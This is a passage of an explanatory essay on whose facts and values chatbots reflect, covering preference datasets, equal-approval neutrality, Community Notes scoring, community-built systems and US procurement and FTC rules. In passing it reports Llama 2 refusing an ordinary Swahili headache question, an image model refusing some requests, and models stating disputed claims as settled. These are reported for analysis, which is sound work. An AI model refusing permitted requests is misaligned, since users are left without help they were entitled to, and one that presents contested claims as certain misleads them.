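Another group of experts reviewed the rules against legal standards and human rights principles and found some tensions. The researchers left this feedback out of the published rules, but they think deferring to experts may sometimes be a necessary corrective. A team that deferred to experts would have to decide which ones could overrule a community, and on which subjects.

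### What ratings leave out

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described what they wanted from a chatbot, then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. Before the conversations, they rated how important various qualities were in a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89. Alignment with their own values averaged only 54, and people disagreed much more about its importance.

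Most participants thought it important for a chatbot to get its facts right, and many were less concerned about whether it shared their values. But they were asked whether facts matter, not whose account of the facts the chatbot should use.

The ratings of answers don't show this either because, like other preference scores, they mix beliefs, values and tastes. Some participants asked nearly identical questions, such as whether God exists, and still preferred different answers. Participants also tended to rate longer answers higher and refusals lower.

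No single model suited most people. In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice among four only about 45% of the time.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which is meant to help developers build systems that represent a wider range of preferences. It argues that the usual way of collecting ratings can't capture some preferences at all. Suppose a rater in the fishing community compares two answers that both use the survey's 30%. The rater may prefer the clearer or kinder one, but can't show that they trust the logbooks more. More raters wouldn't help unless somebody also offered them an answer based on the logbooks.

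### Neutrality as equal approval

If people disagree about which account is right, a developer could avoid choosing an authority by looking for an answer that both sides accept. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposes a way to find one, called maximum equal approval. The rule is that as many people as possible on each side of a controversial topic should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who say so should be the same on both sides.

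He first rejects two simpler definitions of a neutral AI. One is an AI that never changes anyone's political views. Developers could train for this, but the system would have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might change someone's mind. The other is an AI that says only true things, which isn't enough because people can deceive each other by choosing which true facts to share.

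Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, made the definition precise and tested it. They couldn't use the earlier datasets, because Community Alignment has no political prompts and PRISM doesn't record which side of an issue each participant is on. Their rule first discards any answer if another has higher approval from one side and at least equal approval from the other. From the remaining answers, it picks the one with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

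The team recruited 7,434 Americans and asked them about 20 issues, such as abortion and gun control. Each participant stated a position on four of the issues and rated one AI answer on each. Some answers were a model's normal reply and some argued for one side. Others gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval runs from 0 to 1, and these are averages over all 20 issues:

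| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, normal reply | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, normal reply | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

On these averages, Grok's normal reply is as evenly balanced as the two-paragraph answer, but the rule discards it because both sides prefer the two-paragraph answer. When the researchers applied the rule to each issue separately, the two-paragraph answer won on 60% of issues.

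Every issue had at least one answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides. On average, people's approval of the two-paragraph answer was less than 10% below their approval of one that argued their own side, but on abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower. Some participants objected to the whole idea, including one who wrote of school vouchers that there are "not two sides of this coin".

In *Position*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that true political neutrality is impossible, partly because bias enters through training data, algorithms and how people use a system. Maximum equal approval doesn't require a system free of these influences, because it depends only on how people on each side receive the answer.

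The test provides little evidence about factual disputes because the researchers chose issues that depend on values. They asked whether people favour policies such as a carbon tax, not whether the climate is changing. Yet Stray and colleagues don't think the two kinds of question are easy to separate. They point out that people's values affect which sources and methods they find credible, and they suspect that most disputes about facts are really about sources and how to interpret them.

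### How Community Notes chooses a note

Community Notes, on the social network X, applies a similar idea to claims of fact. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. X doesn't simply publish the notes with the most votes. In its basic form, the algorithm models each rating as a sum of four parts:

rating = general mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

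The general mean is how favourable ratings are overall. The rater term is higher for people who mark almost everything as helpful, so their praise counts for less. The viewpoint factors are positive or negative numbers whose product is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the helpfulness left over after the other terms are accounted for.

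The program's input doesn't include anybody's politics. It starts with rough values for all these numbers and adjusts them until the ratings they predict fit the real ones as closely as possible. People who consistently agree end up with similar viewpoint factors. The program then shows a note if the note's own term is high enough.

Suppose 100 people in the fishing community rate three notes on a post about the cod. Ninety of them trust the survey and have a viewpoint of +1. The other ten are fishers with a viewpoint of −1. A rating is 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful. The general mean is 0.4, all the rater terms are zero, and a note needs a term above 0.4.

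| Note | Helpful to the 90 | Helpful to the 10 fishers | Helpful overall | Note term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The survey puts the chance of collapse at 30%." | 100% | 20% | 92% | 0.20 |
| "The survey didn't cover the eastern bay." | 90% | 80% | 89% | 0.45 |
| "The cod have moved to the eastern bay." | 10% | 100% | 19% | 0.15 |

For the first note, let n be the note term and v the note's viewpoint. The two groups' average ratings give

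0.4 + n + v = 1.0 and 0.4 + n − v = 0.2,

so n is 0.2 and v is 0.4. The algorithm attributes much of this note's popularity to its viewpoint and doesn't show it. The second note is slightly less popular overall, but its viewpoint is only 0.05 and its own term is 0.45, so the algorithm shows it.

In this example, the note term is the average of the two groups' ratings minus the general mean, so its value doesn't depend on one group being nine times the size of the other. A working system also has to stop a handful of ratings from producing extreme values, which the example leaves out.

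### Approval and truth

Neither maximum equal approval nor Community Notes checks whether an answer is true. Even if the note about the survey's 30% accurately reported the best available estimate, the algorithm would leave it out because most of the fishers dislike it.

Stray and colleagues accept that an answer people approve of isn't necessarily true, but expect their rule to favour accuracy in practice. If an answer misleads people in one side's favour, the other side has a reason to notice and mark it down. They cite a 2025 study of crowdsourced fact-checking which found that political motives helped more than they hindered. They leave it to future research whether the same is true of chatbot answers.

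The argument works best when one side can recognise the other's mistakes. It doesn't protect against a mistake that both sides make. If the scientists and the fishers all wrongly believed that cod never leave the bay, a correct answer would lose approval from everyone. The argument also works poorly when one side is wrong. Suppose a plain, accurate answer gets approval of 0.9 from one side and 0.3 from the other, while a vaguer answer gets 0.65 from both. Neither answer is better for both sides, so the rule picks the one with the smaller gap, which is the vaguer answer.

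A community might reasonably give up some accuracy for a chatbot that more people trust. Stray and colleagues value neutrality because it keeps people on all sides using the same source, and an accurate chatbot can't inform people who refuse to consult it. Whether the added trust justifies the lost accuracy depends on the question. A vague answer about the purpose of school vouchers does less harm than a vague answer about the dose of a medicine.

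### Small groups that know more

The fishers in the example can keep the first note from appearing, but they can't get their own note shown. If the cod really have moved to the eastern bay, the ten people who know it have no way to inform the other ninety. Group-aware consensus works the same way. A statement that 10% of one group and 100% of the other agree with scores 0.10, far below the cut-off that Huang and colleagues used.

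A minority has even this veto only if the procedure recognises it as a group. Polis divided Huang's participants into two groups, so a few dozen people with unusual knowledge would have fallen inside one or both, where the rest could outvote them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process "a kind of rule by the majority", which is a fair description of each group.

PRISM shows how an average can conceal the effect on a minority. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting different samples of 100 Americans choose one model for everyone. When all 100 were white, the population as a whole seemed slightly more satisfied than when the sample was representative, but people who weren't white were worse off.

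Somebody therefore has to decide who counts as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest deciding by group size. If n people are divided into k sides, a clustering method can guarantee representation to any like-minded group of at least n / k people. In a community of 1,000 with four sides, that means 250 people. A group of 50 fishers would be guaranteed representation only if there were 20 sides, and an answer covering 20 positions would be too long to be much use. The researchers acknowledge that this method represents people and not ideas. How much a group knows does not affect whether it gets a place.

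They also consider the objection that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. They reply that equal approval already gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, that openly favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker. These are reasons to start from equality, but the researchers accept that giving one side's approval more weight may sometimes be better. This doesn't settle the question of political separation, because a dispute about whose sources to trust becomes a dispute about who counts as a side, and people with power may help decide that too.

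In focus groups like those of Bergman and colleagues, researchers can hear from a small group without putting its knowledge to a vote. The fishers could explain where they have been catching cod, and the researchers could ask how they know. Measuring approval can help people decide what to do next. Most of the survey's supporters rejected the claim that the cod had moved, but they accepted the note that the survey hadn't covered the eastern bay. They and the fishers might then agree to send a boat there to look.

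## Systems that communities build on their own sources

Surveys and votes give people a say over a model whose facts come from elsewhere. Some communities, and some organisations that work for them, have chosen the sources themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, builds speech tools from recordings of Māori speakers. A private company built Magisterium AI, which answers questions using Catholic documents. In Kenya, the charity Jacaranda Health adapted an American model to Swahili for a service that advises pregnant women.

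In each case, it matters who made the underlying model, who chose the sources, who resolves conflicts between them, and what happens when they conflict with outside evidence. A working system proves that its combination of model, sources and values is possible, but not that alignment requires it. Proving that would require giving the same community a second system with the same values but different sources, and finding that it served people worse.

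### Te Hiku Media's speech tools

Te Hiku Media belongs collectively to five iwi (tribes) of New Zealand's far north, according to a media release on the website of the public broadcaster RNZ. The New Zealand magazine The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku trains its models only on material whose contributors have consented, and that the contributors keep ownership of it. The archive includes about 1,000 hours of speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language.

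An article that Telkom University (2026) republished reports that Te Hiku's speech recognition is 92% accurate for Māori and 82% for bilingual speech. Both figures are averages, which can hide poor results for a particular dialect. Te Hiku relied on outside help. It used a toolkit from the chip company Nvidia, according to Lee's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*, on Nvidia's own blog. A New Zealand ministry funds Te Hiku's larger project, Papa Reo, which Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak* describes as a platform for smaller Indigenous communities to develop their own tools.

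A licence named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, governs the data. Under the version Te Hiku Media wrote for its transcription service, people who submit data remain its guardians and may share it as the customs associated with it allow. The licence also forbids using the tools for discrimination or surveillance. The release on RNZ's site lists conditions for one set of recordings. Nobody may reuse the recordings in a form the parties haven't agreed to, and a review must check how well the tools handle dialects and names that people no longer use.

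Speech recognition is an unusually easy case for giving a community epistemic authority, because fluent speakers are the best evidence of how people speak Māori. Outside evidence can rarely contradict them, and if they disagree with a foreign company's model about a vowel, the model is wrong. Disagreements between speakers of different dialects are harder to settle. Even a perfect transcript of an elder talking about fish stocks would not show whether the elder was right.

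Te Hiku Media's complaint about larger companies is about control as well as accuracy. Its *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* points readers to its evaluation of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recogniser, which it calls "another case study in Colonisation". A community could object to losing control of its recordings even if a model trained on them transcribed every word correctly.

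### Magisterium AI

The word "magisterium" refers both to the Catholic Church's authority to teach and to what it teaches. Magisterium AI, however, belongs to Longbeard, a private company run by the entrepreneur Matthew Harvey Sanders. The system launched in 2023, according to a critical commentary in the National Catholic Reporter. Religion News Service's *Artificial intelligence program poised to shake up Catholic education, doctrine* explains that Longbeard chooses the system's documents and that the system uses the same kind of technology as ChatGPT.

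The collection has grown quickly. Hot Air's *Theology and the AI Machine* (2024) reproduces an early description of 456 church documents, including the Bible, the Catechism and 90 encyclicals (formal letters from popes). *Catholic chat bot*, from the US bishops' conference (USCCB), reports more than 5,700 official documents and 2,300 works of theology and philosophy. Brasch's later article, *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?*, puts the total at 27,000. Even at its largest, the collection is tiny beside the trillions of words from which chatbots usually learn to write, so the underlying model almost certainly learned its language, and a good deal about the world, from text that no Catholic institution selected.

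Sanders claimed that the system "doesn't hallucinate". Father Michael Baggot, a professor at a pontifical university in Rome, made the weaker claim in National Catholic Register's *Magisterium AI* that a restricted database makes false answers from unreliable sources much less likely. That is plausible, but a model can still misread a reliable document or apply it to the wrong question.

The National Catholic Reporter's commentator found what looks like an example when asking the system three times about women deacons. The system presented as fact that the Church "definitively teaches" that women cannot be ordained as deacons, but according to the commentator, the Church is still discussing the question. The system cited two articles from a conservative academic journal alongside official texts, and implied that Pope Francis's statements about women priests also covered deacons. One critic's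 test on one subject can't show how often such mistakes happen. The commentator also found that the system gave standard Catholic teaching on several other disputed subjects, including homosexuality.

The Church has its own ways of ranking documents. A council's decree, for example, carries more weight than a theologian's article. A developer still has to turn that ranking into software. China Christian Daily's *Magisterium AI vs Large Language Models* (2025) reports a talk in which Father Ang listed the remaining challenges, including filtering the documents, adding sources other than official texts, and ranking sources by recency and authority. Recency and authority can conflict, since a new journal article has less authority than an old decree.

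Whether outside evidence matters depends on the question. Church documents are the right evidence for what the Church teaches. But the system also stated that no woman had ever been sacramentally ordained as a deacon, which is partly a historical claim. The commentator says this goes "against all evidence". Assessing it requires knowing both how the Church defines a sacrament and what early Christian communities did, and a collection of church documents might not contain enough about what those communities did.

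Sanders says the system has no official standing. "The AI is not the Magisterium," he wrote in reply to a call to delete it, which Catholic Stand's *“Magisterium” is a Library and a Catholic ChatGPT* discusses. He sees it as a way to search the Church's collective memory. Yet Longbeard, a company with no right to teach doctrine, decides which documents the system draws on, and it claims up to 100,000 users a month.

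### UlizaLlama and the nurses

Jacaranda Health's service, PROMPTS, first texted appointment reminders to pregnant women, who began to write back with questions. Nurses answered these on their own at first, but software now helps them because women send 15,000 questions a day, according to WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). Williams (2026), in *How one SMS service keeps AI working for 4.4 million mothers*, reports Jacaranda's claim that it has reached 4.4 million women in four African countries.

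According to Jacaranda Health's *Model Card for UlizaLlama*, the charity's developers continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 on about 322 million tokens, or word fragments, of Swahili. They then fine-tuned it on requests and replies in Swahili and English. Meta had pretrained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens, roughly 6,000 times as many, so much of what UlizaLlama can state about the world probably still comes from text that Meta chose. Jacaranda built later versions on Llama 3.

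The model card compares the two models' answers to the same questions in Swahili. When asked what causes headaches, Llama 2 refused to answer, as though the user had asked for slurs. UlizaLlama listed causes such as stress, infection and dehydration, and advised anyone whose headache persisted to see a health professional. An auditor who saw only Llama 2's refusal might have attributed it to the model's values, when the model had misunderstood the question. UlizaLlama also made mistakes. Its list of the ten best places to visit in Kenya ended with "Coffee Coffee Coffee Farms" and included Mount Kilimanjaro, which is in Tanzania.

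UlizaLlama's headache answer is ordinary medicine in another language, and PROMPTS relies on medical authority in much the same way. *The role of the community of purpose in maternal mHealth interventions* describes how the PROMPTS developers asked mothers in focus groups what they needed to know and combined this with what health workers considered important. Mothers therefore influenced which subjects the service covers, but clinicians kept authority over the medical answers.

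Messages that suggest danger, such as heavy bleeding, go straight to a nurse without any AI reply. These make up about 7% of messages. Accounts differ on whether staff review the replies to the rest. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, says that staff review every reply the software suggests before it goes out. *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women* (Vatsa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the helpdesk sent automated guidance in about 86% of cases. The two accounts may describe different periods, or different uses of the word "automated". Jacaranda Health says that people review and edit the newer models' replies before mothers see them. If so, a nurse's judgement overrides the model's reply whenever the two conflict.

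Vatsa and colleagues also ran a randomised trial of PROMPTS with 6,139 women at 40 health facilities, half of which offered the service. The service improved women's scores in five of six areas, including knowledge and newborn care, by 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of 0.08 would move a typical woman from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The researchers found no significant effect on whether women sought care for danger signs. The trial relied on women's own reports, and some of the researchers worked for Jacaranda.

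The trial ended in August 2022, before UlizaLlama existed, so it tested the service without the model. It also compared PROMPTS with usual care, not with a version that drew on different medical sources, so even a much larger benefit would not have shown that the choice of sources caused it.

Fair Observer's opinion piece *Is AI the Answer to Maternal Mortality in Africa?* (2025) warns that such services may replace local knowledge with solutions that outsiders endorse. PROMPTS does direct women towards formal health care. But nurses in Kenya's hospitals are also part of the community, and many mothers may value reaching one quickly more than getting advice that differs from a hospital's.

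### When local training makes advice worse

The Nigerian organisation HelpMum tested whether local training improves medical advice. In *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare*, Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1, one on maternal health and the other on vaccination. Two Nigerian doctors rated the answers to 100 questions on each subject without knowing which model had written them.

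| | Maternal health | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Training questions and answers | Over 36,000 | Over 9,000 |
| Main difference in the data | A doctor curated about 32% | GPT-4o wrote about 89% from web pages |
| Overall rating, compared with Llama 3.1 | 4.9% higher | 5.2% lower |
| Critical problems, compared with Llama 3.1 | 50% fewer | 192% more |

The doctors preferred the local model's answers on maternal health in 78% of cases, but on vaccination they flagged five times as many safety concerns in the local model's answers as in those from Meta's original. Ajibade and colleagues blame the quality of the vaccination data. They may be right, but the two datasets also differed in size and subject, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. Both doctors co-authored the study, but they rated the answers blind, which reduces the risk that they favoured their own models.

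HelpMum took much of its material from the World Health Organization and UNICEF, as well as from Nigerian health sites and its own chatbots' conversations, which shows that a local organisation can choose international authorities as its sources. Some of the local perspective came from an American model, GPT-4o, which the researchers used to write questions and answers "from a Nigerian perspective".

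The researchers mention a rumour in Nigeria that vaccines cause infertility and treat it as misinformation. Families who believe the rumour want healthy children and the chance to have more, so a chatbot can serve their values by correcting it.

Traditional medicine would be a harder test. Suppose a healer in the invented fishing community recommends a plant tea for nausea in pregnancy. A licence like Te Hiku's could let the healers decide who may record the recipe, but whether the tea causes miscarriages doesn't depend on who owns the recipe. The healers may have noticed effects that no clinician has studied, so a developer who left out their knowledge could lose useful information. But before the chatbot recommends the tea to a pregnant woman, someone should find out what happened to the women who drank it. Until then, the chatbot could say that local healers use the plant and that nobody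 has tested its safety.

### Varshney's open model with community adapters

HelpMum and Jacaranda both used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, the technique at the centre of Varshney's proposed architecture. A language model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original grid, W, unchanged and trains two thin grids, B and A, whose product is added to it:

adapted grid = W + B × A

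If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the setting HelpMum used, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they contain about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many as W. An organisation can train such an adapter cheaply, and a developer can swap one for another while the system is running.

Varshney would start with an open model and let communities supply their values in whatever form they keep them, including stories, painting and ritual. Specialists would turn this material into adapters and store them in a shared library, where the communities could revise them. A program called an orchestrator would pick one adapter or a mixture of several for each question, based on the question and a description of the social context. It would learn by trying different choices and getting a score for each result. In 2024, Varshney wrote that nobody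 had yet demonstrated such an orchestrator with language models. How to extract values from metaphor was also an open question.

The architecture leaves the pretraining sources unchanged. Varshney assigns the choice of those sources to the company that provides the model, because most communities could not afford to filter the text and retrain the model. If an adapter contains nothing about a medicine or a fish stock, the model will rely on what it learned from the company's text. Jacaranda went further by continuing the pretraining in Swahili.

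The design puts a community's values on top of somebody else's facts. HelpMum's vaccination model shows that an adapter can also make factual answers worse, so the design may not keep values and facts separate in practice. Varshney's own account of Hindu ethics gives another reason for doubt, because it includes context-specific duties under which a doctor who believes in telling the truth may still lie to a patient to prevent shock. A chatbot with an adapter for that duty could have all its medical facts right and still tell the patient something false.

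Varshney accepts that open access isn't enough by itself. He retells the story of Ekalavya, a tribal youth who was refused lessons by a royal archery instructor and taught himself in front of a statue of the man. The instructor later demanded his right thumb in return, and losing it left Ekalavya unable to use what he had learned. An open model could be similarly useless to a community that can't afford the computing power to adapt it.

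A critic in Bot Populi is more suspicious of openness, listing it among the "traps" of AI in an essay based on a 2025 talk. The critic once campaigned for open knowledge but now thinks companies exploit it, and doubts that more diverse data would help. Te Hiku's licence is one response to this problem. It lets people use the tools under certain conditions, but outsiders may find it harder to check or improve a system they can't freely copy.

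### Who speaks for a community

Someone has to accept or refuse those conditions on the community's behalf. According to the article from Telkom University, Keegan, a university researcher who worked on a synthetic Māori voice, chose not to release it publicly. He was discussing its future with the three iwi that the speaker, Katipa, is affiliated with, because he thought they should be its guardians "rather than the university". Existing institutions make such decisions easier, although members of an iwi can disagree with its leaders.

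Deciding who may use a voice is also simpler than deciding who may vouch for a claim. Shedlock told The Spinoff that the meaning of Māori knowledge changes when nobody in the community has vouched for it as correct or truthful, and that many people hold such knowledge at any one time. A developer who asked only one of them might miss a disagreement, and Táíwò's criticism of deferring to whoever is in the room would apply.

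Jason Edward Lewis edited the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020) after two workshops in Hawaiʻi. The paper's contributors, who came from communities in New Zealand, Australia, North America and the Pacific, expect each community to have its own approach. They say that reading the paper is no substitute for a relationship with a particular community. A single "Indigenous" data set is therefore unlikely to suit everyone. Lewis and the Māori scholar Hēmi Whaanga went on to lead Abundant Intelligences, a research programme that develops AI from Indigenous knowledge systems.

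Varshney documents sharper disagreements within Hinduism. Some critics object that the tolerant tradition he draws on is a nostalgic ideal that does a disservice to social justice. They point to patriarchal texts and to the oppression of tribal peoples and Dalits, the groups below the traditional caste hierarchy. Others reply that people can separate Hinduism from caste and recover its more compassionate side. Hindu nationalists have borrowed decolonial arguments to justify laws and vigilante violence against Muslims, which Varshney condemns. He admits that his own Hinduism is "stuck around 1970", when his parents left India.

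His library of adapters could include more than one side of this dispute. One adapter might draw on an orthodox reading of the Bhagavad Gita, and another on the critical reading by B. R. Ambedkar, who championed Dalit rights. But when a Dalit woman asks the chatbot whom she may marry, the orchestrator has to pick one adapter or blend the two. Its choice will depend on how someone has described her social context and on who gave the scores it learned from.

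## Laws and official rules on truthful and neutral AI

Governments also try to influence what chatbots tell people. They can make rules about a system's values, its sources or both, and enforce them with powers that survey teams and community projects lack. The US federal government has used its position as a large customer and its law against deceptive business practices for this purpose. China sets conditions for any chatbot offered to its public, and officials in India and Turkey have acted after chatbots gave certain answers about national leaders.

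### Two principles for the models that agencies buy

In July 2025, President Trump signed the White House's *Executive Order 14319* (2025) on "woke AI" in the federal government. Under the order, agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, means that a model asked for facts or analysis must be truthful, prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, means that models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

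The order is a legal attempt to separate facts from values, with one principle for each. Like the Swiss team's sorting of training questions, it depends on people agreeing on which questions are factual.

Supporters can point to the three incidents the order describes. One model changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. A third asserted that a user shouldn't "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The first is a factual error that anyone can check, whatever they think of diversity. The second is unequal treatment and the third is a moral judgement, so more accurate facts wouldn't have prevented either.

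The order's definition of DEI also mixes facts with values. It covers both distorting facts about race or sex and the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. People use these terms in political arguments, but also in hypotheses that researchers can test, for instance by sending employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent race. A model that accurately reported the results of such tests would satisfy the first principle but, on a strict reading, might violate the second. The order names no dogma associated with the political right, although its ban on partisan judgements would apply to right-wing dogma too.

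Supporters can reply that any customer may decide what to buy. In the order, the White House acknowledges that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and it tells the budget office to leave vendors room for different approaches. But Trump wanted the order to have a wider influence, and he encouraged all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025). A company that sells nearly the same model to agencies and the public may also find it cheaper to change the model for everyone.

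### What vendors have to show

The budget office turned the order into purchasing rules that December, in a memorandum numbered M-26-04. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
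- guidance for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency can ask for more information if its planned use requires it. This may include what the developer did to make answers factual, which answers the filters block, and how the developer has instructed the model to respond when reliable information is missing or contradictory. The agency can also ask about changes made to comply with the rules of any other government, including a US state. To assess neutrality, it can request the results of tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. For example, a tester might ask the model for arguments for and against gun control, then check whether the arguments are equally thorough.

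These disclosures would help people find out whose account a model uses. But the memorandum has no test for whether an answer is true and no ranking of sources for when they conflict. Where practicable, agencies should also avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights.

Agencies should make the relevant requirements material to the contract, so that they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, the vendor then pays for taking the model out of service. The rules don't apply to national security systems, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

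### When the vendor and the agency disagree

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the department's contracting officers, applies these rules to purchases in which AI is a predominant part of the goods or services. For now, it excludes the management and operating contracts under which outside organisations run most of the department's laboratories, because applying the policy to research is complicated.

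The letter includes a contract clause that requires contractors to promise that they used reasonable processes to make answers factual, including "curated data sources". They must also give notice of major changes to training data that they know of and can disclose, test for political bias, and check each year that the system still complies. If the government "reasonably determines" that a contractor has materially failed to comply, it can send a notice and give the contractor a set period to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend some of the system's functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance reviews, or end the contract.

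The government therefore makes the first decision about whether an answer is accurate or neutral. Suppose the ministry in the invented fishing community had bought its chatbot under this clause, and the chatbot told people that estimates of the risk to the cod ranged from 10% to 30%. The ministry might object that its survey is the only reliable information, so the chatbot should say 30%. The vendor might reply that the logbooks are reliable too, and that the truth-seeking principle requires the chatbot to acknowledge contradictory evidence. The principle can't settle this dispute, because the two sides disagree about what counts as reliable.

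The word "reasonably" gives the vendor some protection. The vendor could challenge the ministry's decision, as contractors can in other disputes with the US government. A judge could then consider whether the ministry had good grounds without deciding how many cod there are. But a vendor waiting for payment may prefer to change the answer. The fishers would have even less influence, since the order creates no rights that outsiders can enforce.

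The two principles can also conflict. Under the clause, a system's default answers may not "promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". The belief that vaccines cause autism is a viewpoint, and an accurate answer about vaccines disadvantages it. A vendor could defend such an answer under the truth-seeking principle, but the clause doesn't specify which principle takes priority. The conflict might be common, since reward models trained for truthfulness usually leaned left. If training for accuracy had the same effect on a vendor's model, the vendor might fail a neutrality test as a result.

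### Hidden steering as deception

The order covers only what the government buys. A year later, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, proposed a policy that would also cover products sold to the public. The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies an existing ban on deceptive business practices to companies that market AI. To be deceptive, a claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions.

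According to *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a blog post by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the FTC reasons that companies have led people to expect AI systems designed to give accurate answers and pursue the user's objectives. A company that secretly designs its system to pursue another objective may therefore be deceiving users. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to distort answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices" in the facts. Ordinary mistakes caused by the limits of the technology don't count as deception. A company can also avoid liability by telling users what its system is designed to do, but a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough.

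The FTC supports its claim about users' expectations with the companies' advertising. According to the trade publication PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the agency cites Anthropic describing Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI describing its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking". It also cites a figure from a magazine column that more than 90% of users don't check AI answers further.

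Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, points out that the legal argument is about what companies claim about their models, not what the models tell people. A company could legally sell a chatbot with a strong political agenda if it didn't lead customers to expect otherwise. Like Christiano's definition of alignment, the argument is mainly about what someone is trying to do. If investigators found a hidden instruction to favour one party at the expense of accuracy, the FTC could prove deception without deciding whether every answer was true.

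The theory works less well when a developer sincerely believes that its changes make the answers more accurate. Suppose a model's account of a former colony relies on colonial officials' records, and the developer gives more weight to testimony from the people they ruled. The developer may think it is filling a gap in the evidence, while the FTC may think the developer is distorting the facts to correct a historical injustice. To decide who is right, the FTC would need its own view of which sources are more reliable. Arnold & Porter expects companies to object that the proposal doesn't clearly define "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives".

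Some public comments supported the basic aim. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, agrees that people who use AI for important decisions deserve to know if it pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect, but he thinks other parts of the proposal depart from the FTC's usual legal analysis. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, argues in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) that the integrity of AI systems is a consumer protection issue because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions.

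Opponents fear that the FTC would end up ruling on what is true. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth". Companies may also claim that the US Constitution protects their decisions about a model's output, as it protects an editor's decisions. The FTC would probably reply that it is acting only against misleading advertising, which the Constitution does not protect.

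Moriarty, who advised the FTC's previous chair, sees another legal weakness. The FTC treats selling a chatbot as an implied promise that its answers are free of ideology, which a company breaks if it doesn't disclose an agenda. But in an earlier case about fuel spraying from tractors, the agency refused to treat silence alone as deception because that theory would have had almost no limits. Moriarty also finds the proposal hard to reconcile with the record of Andrew Ferguson, the current chairman, who had opposed a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot partly on free speech grounds. That complaint isn't public, so Ferguson may have had good reasons.

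Evans and colleagues had warned in "Truthful AI" that political interests could capture whoever judges an AI's truthfulness. In the FTC's announcement (2026), Ferguson said public comments would help the agency write a final policy that advances President Trump's goal of American dominance in AI. A company accused of bias might reasonably doubt the FTC's independence after that statement, though it doesn't prove that the FTC would judge cases unfairly.

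The FTC doesn't appear to have finalised the statement. At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as proposed, with no effective date. Mint's *‘Everyone should be deeply suspicious’* (2026) also calls it a proposal. Even a final version would have limited legal force, because policy statements are normally the least binding guidance an agency issues, according to *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), an article by the law firm BCLP.

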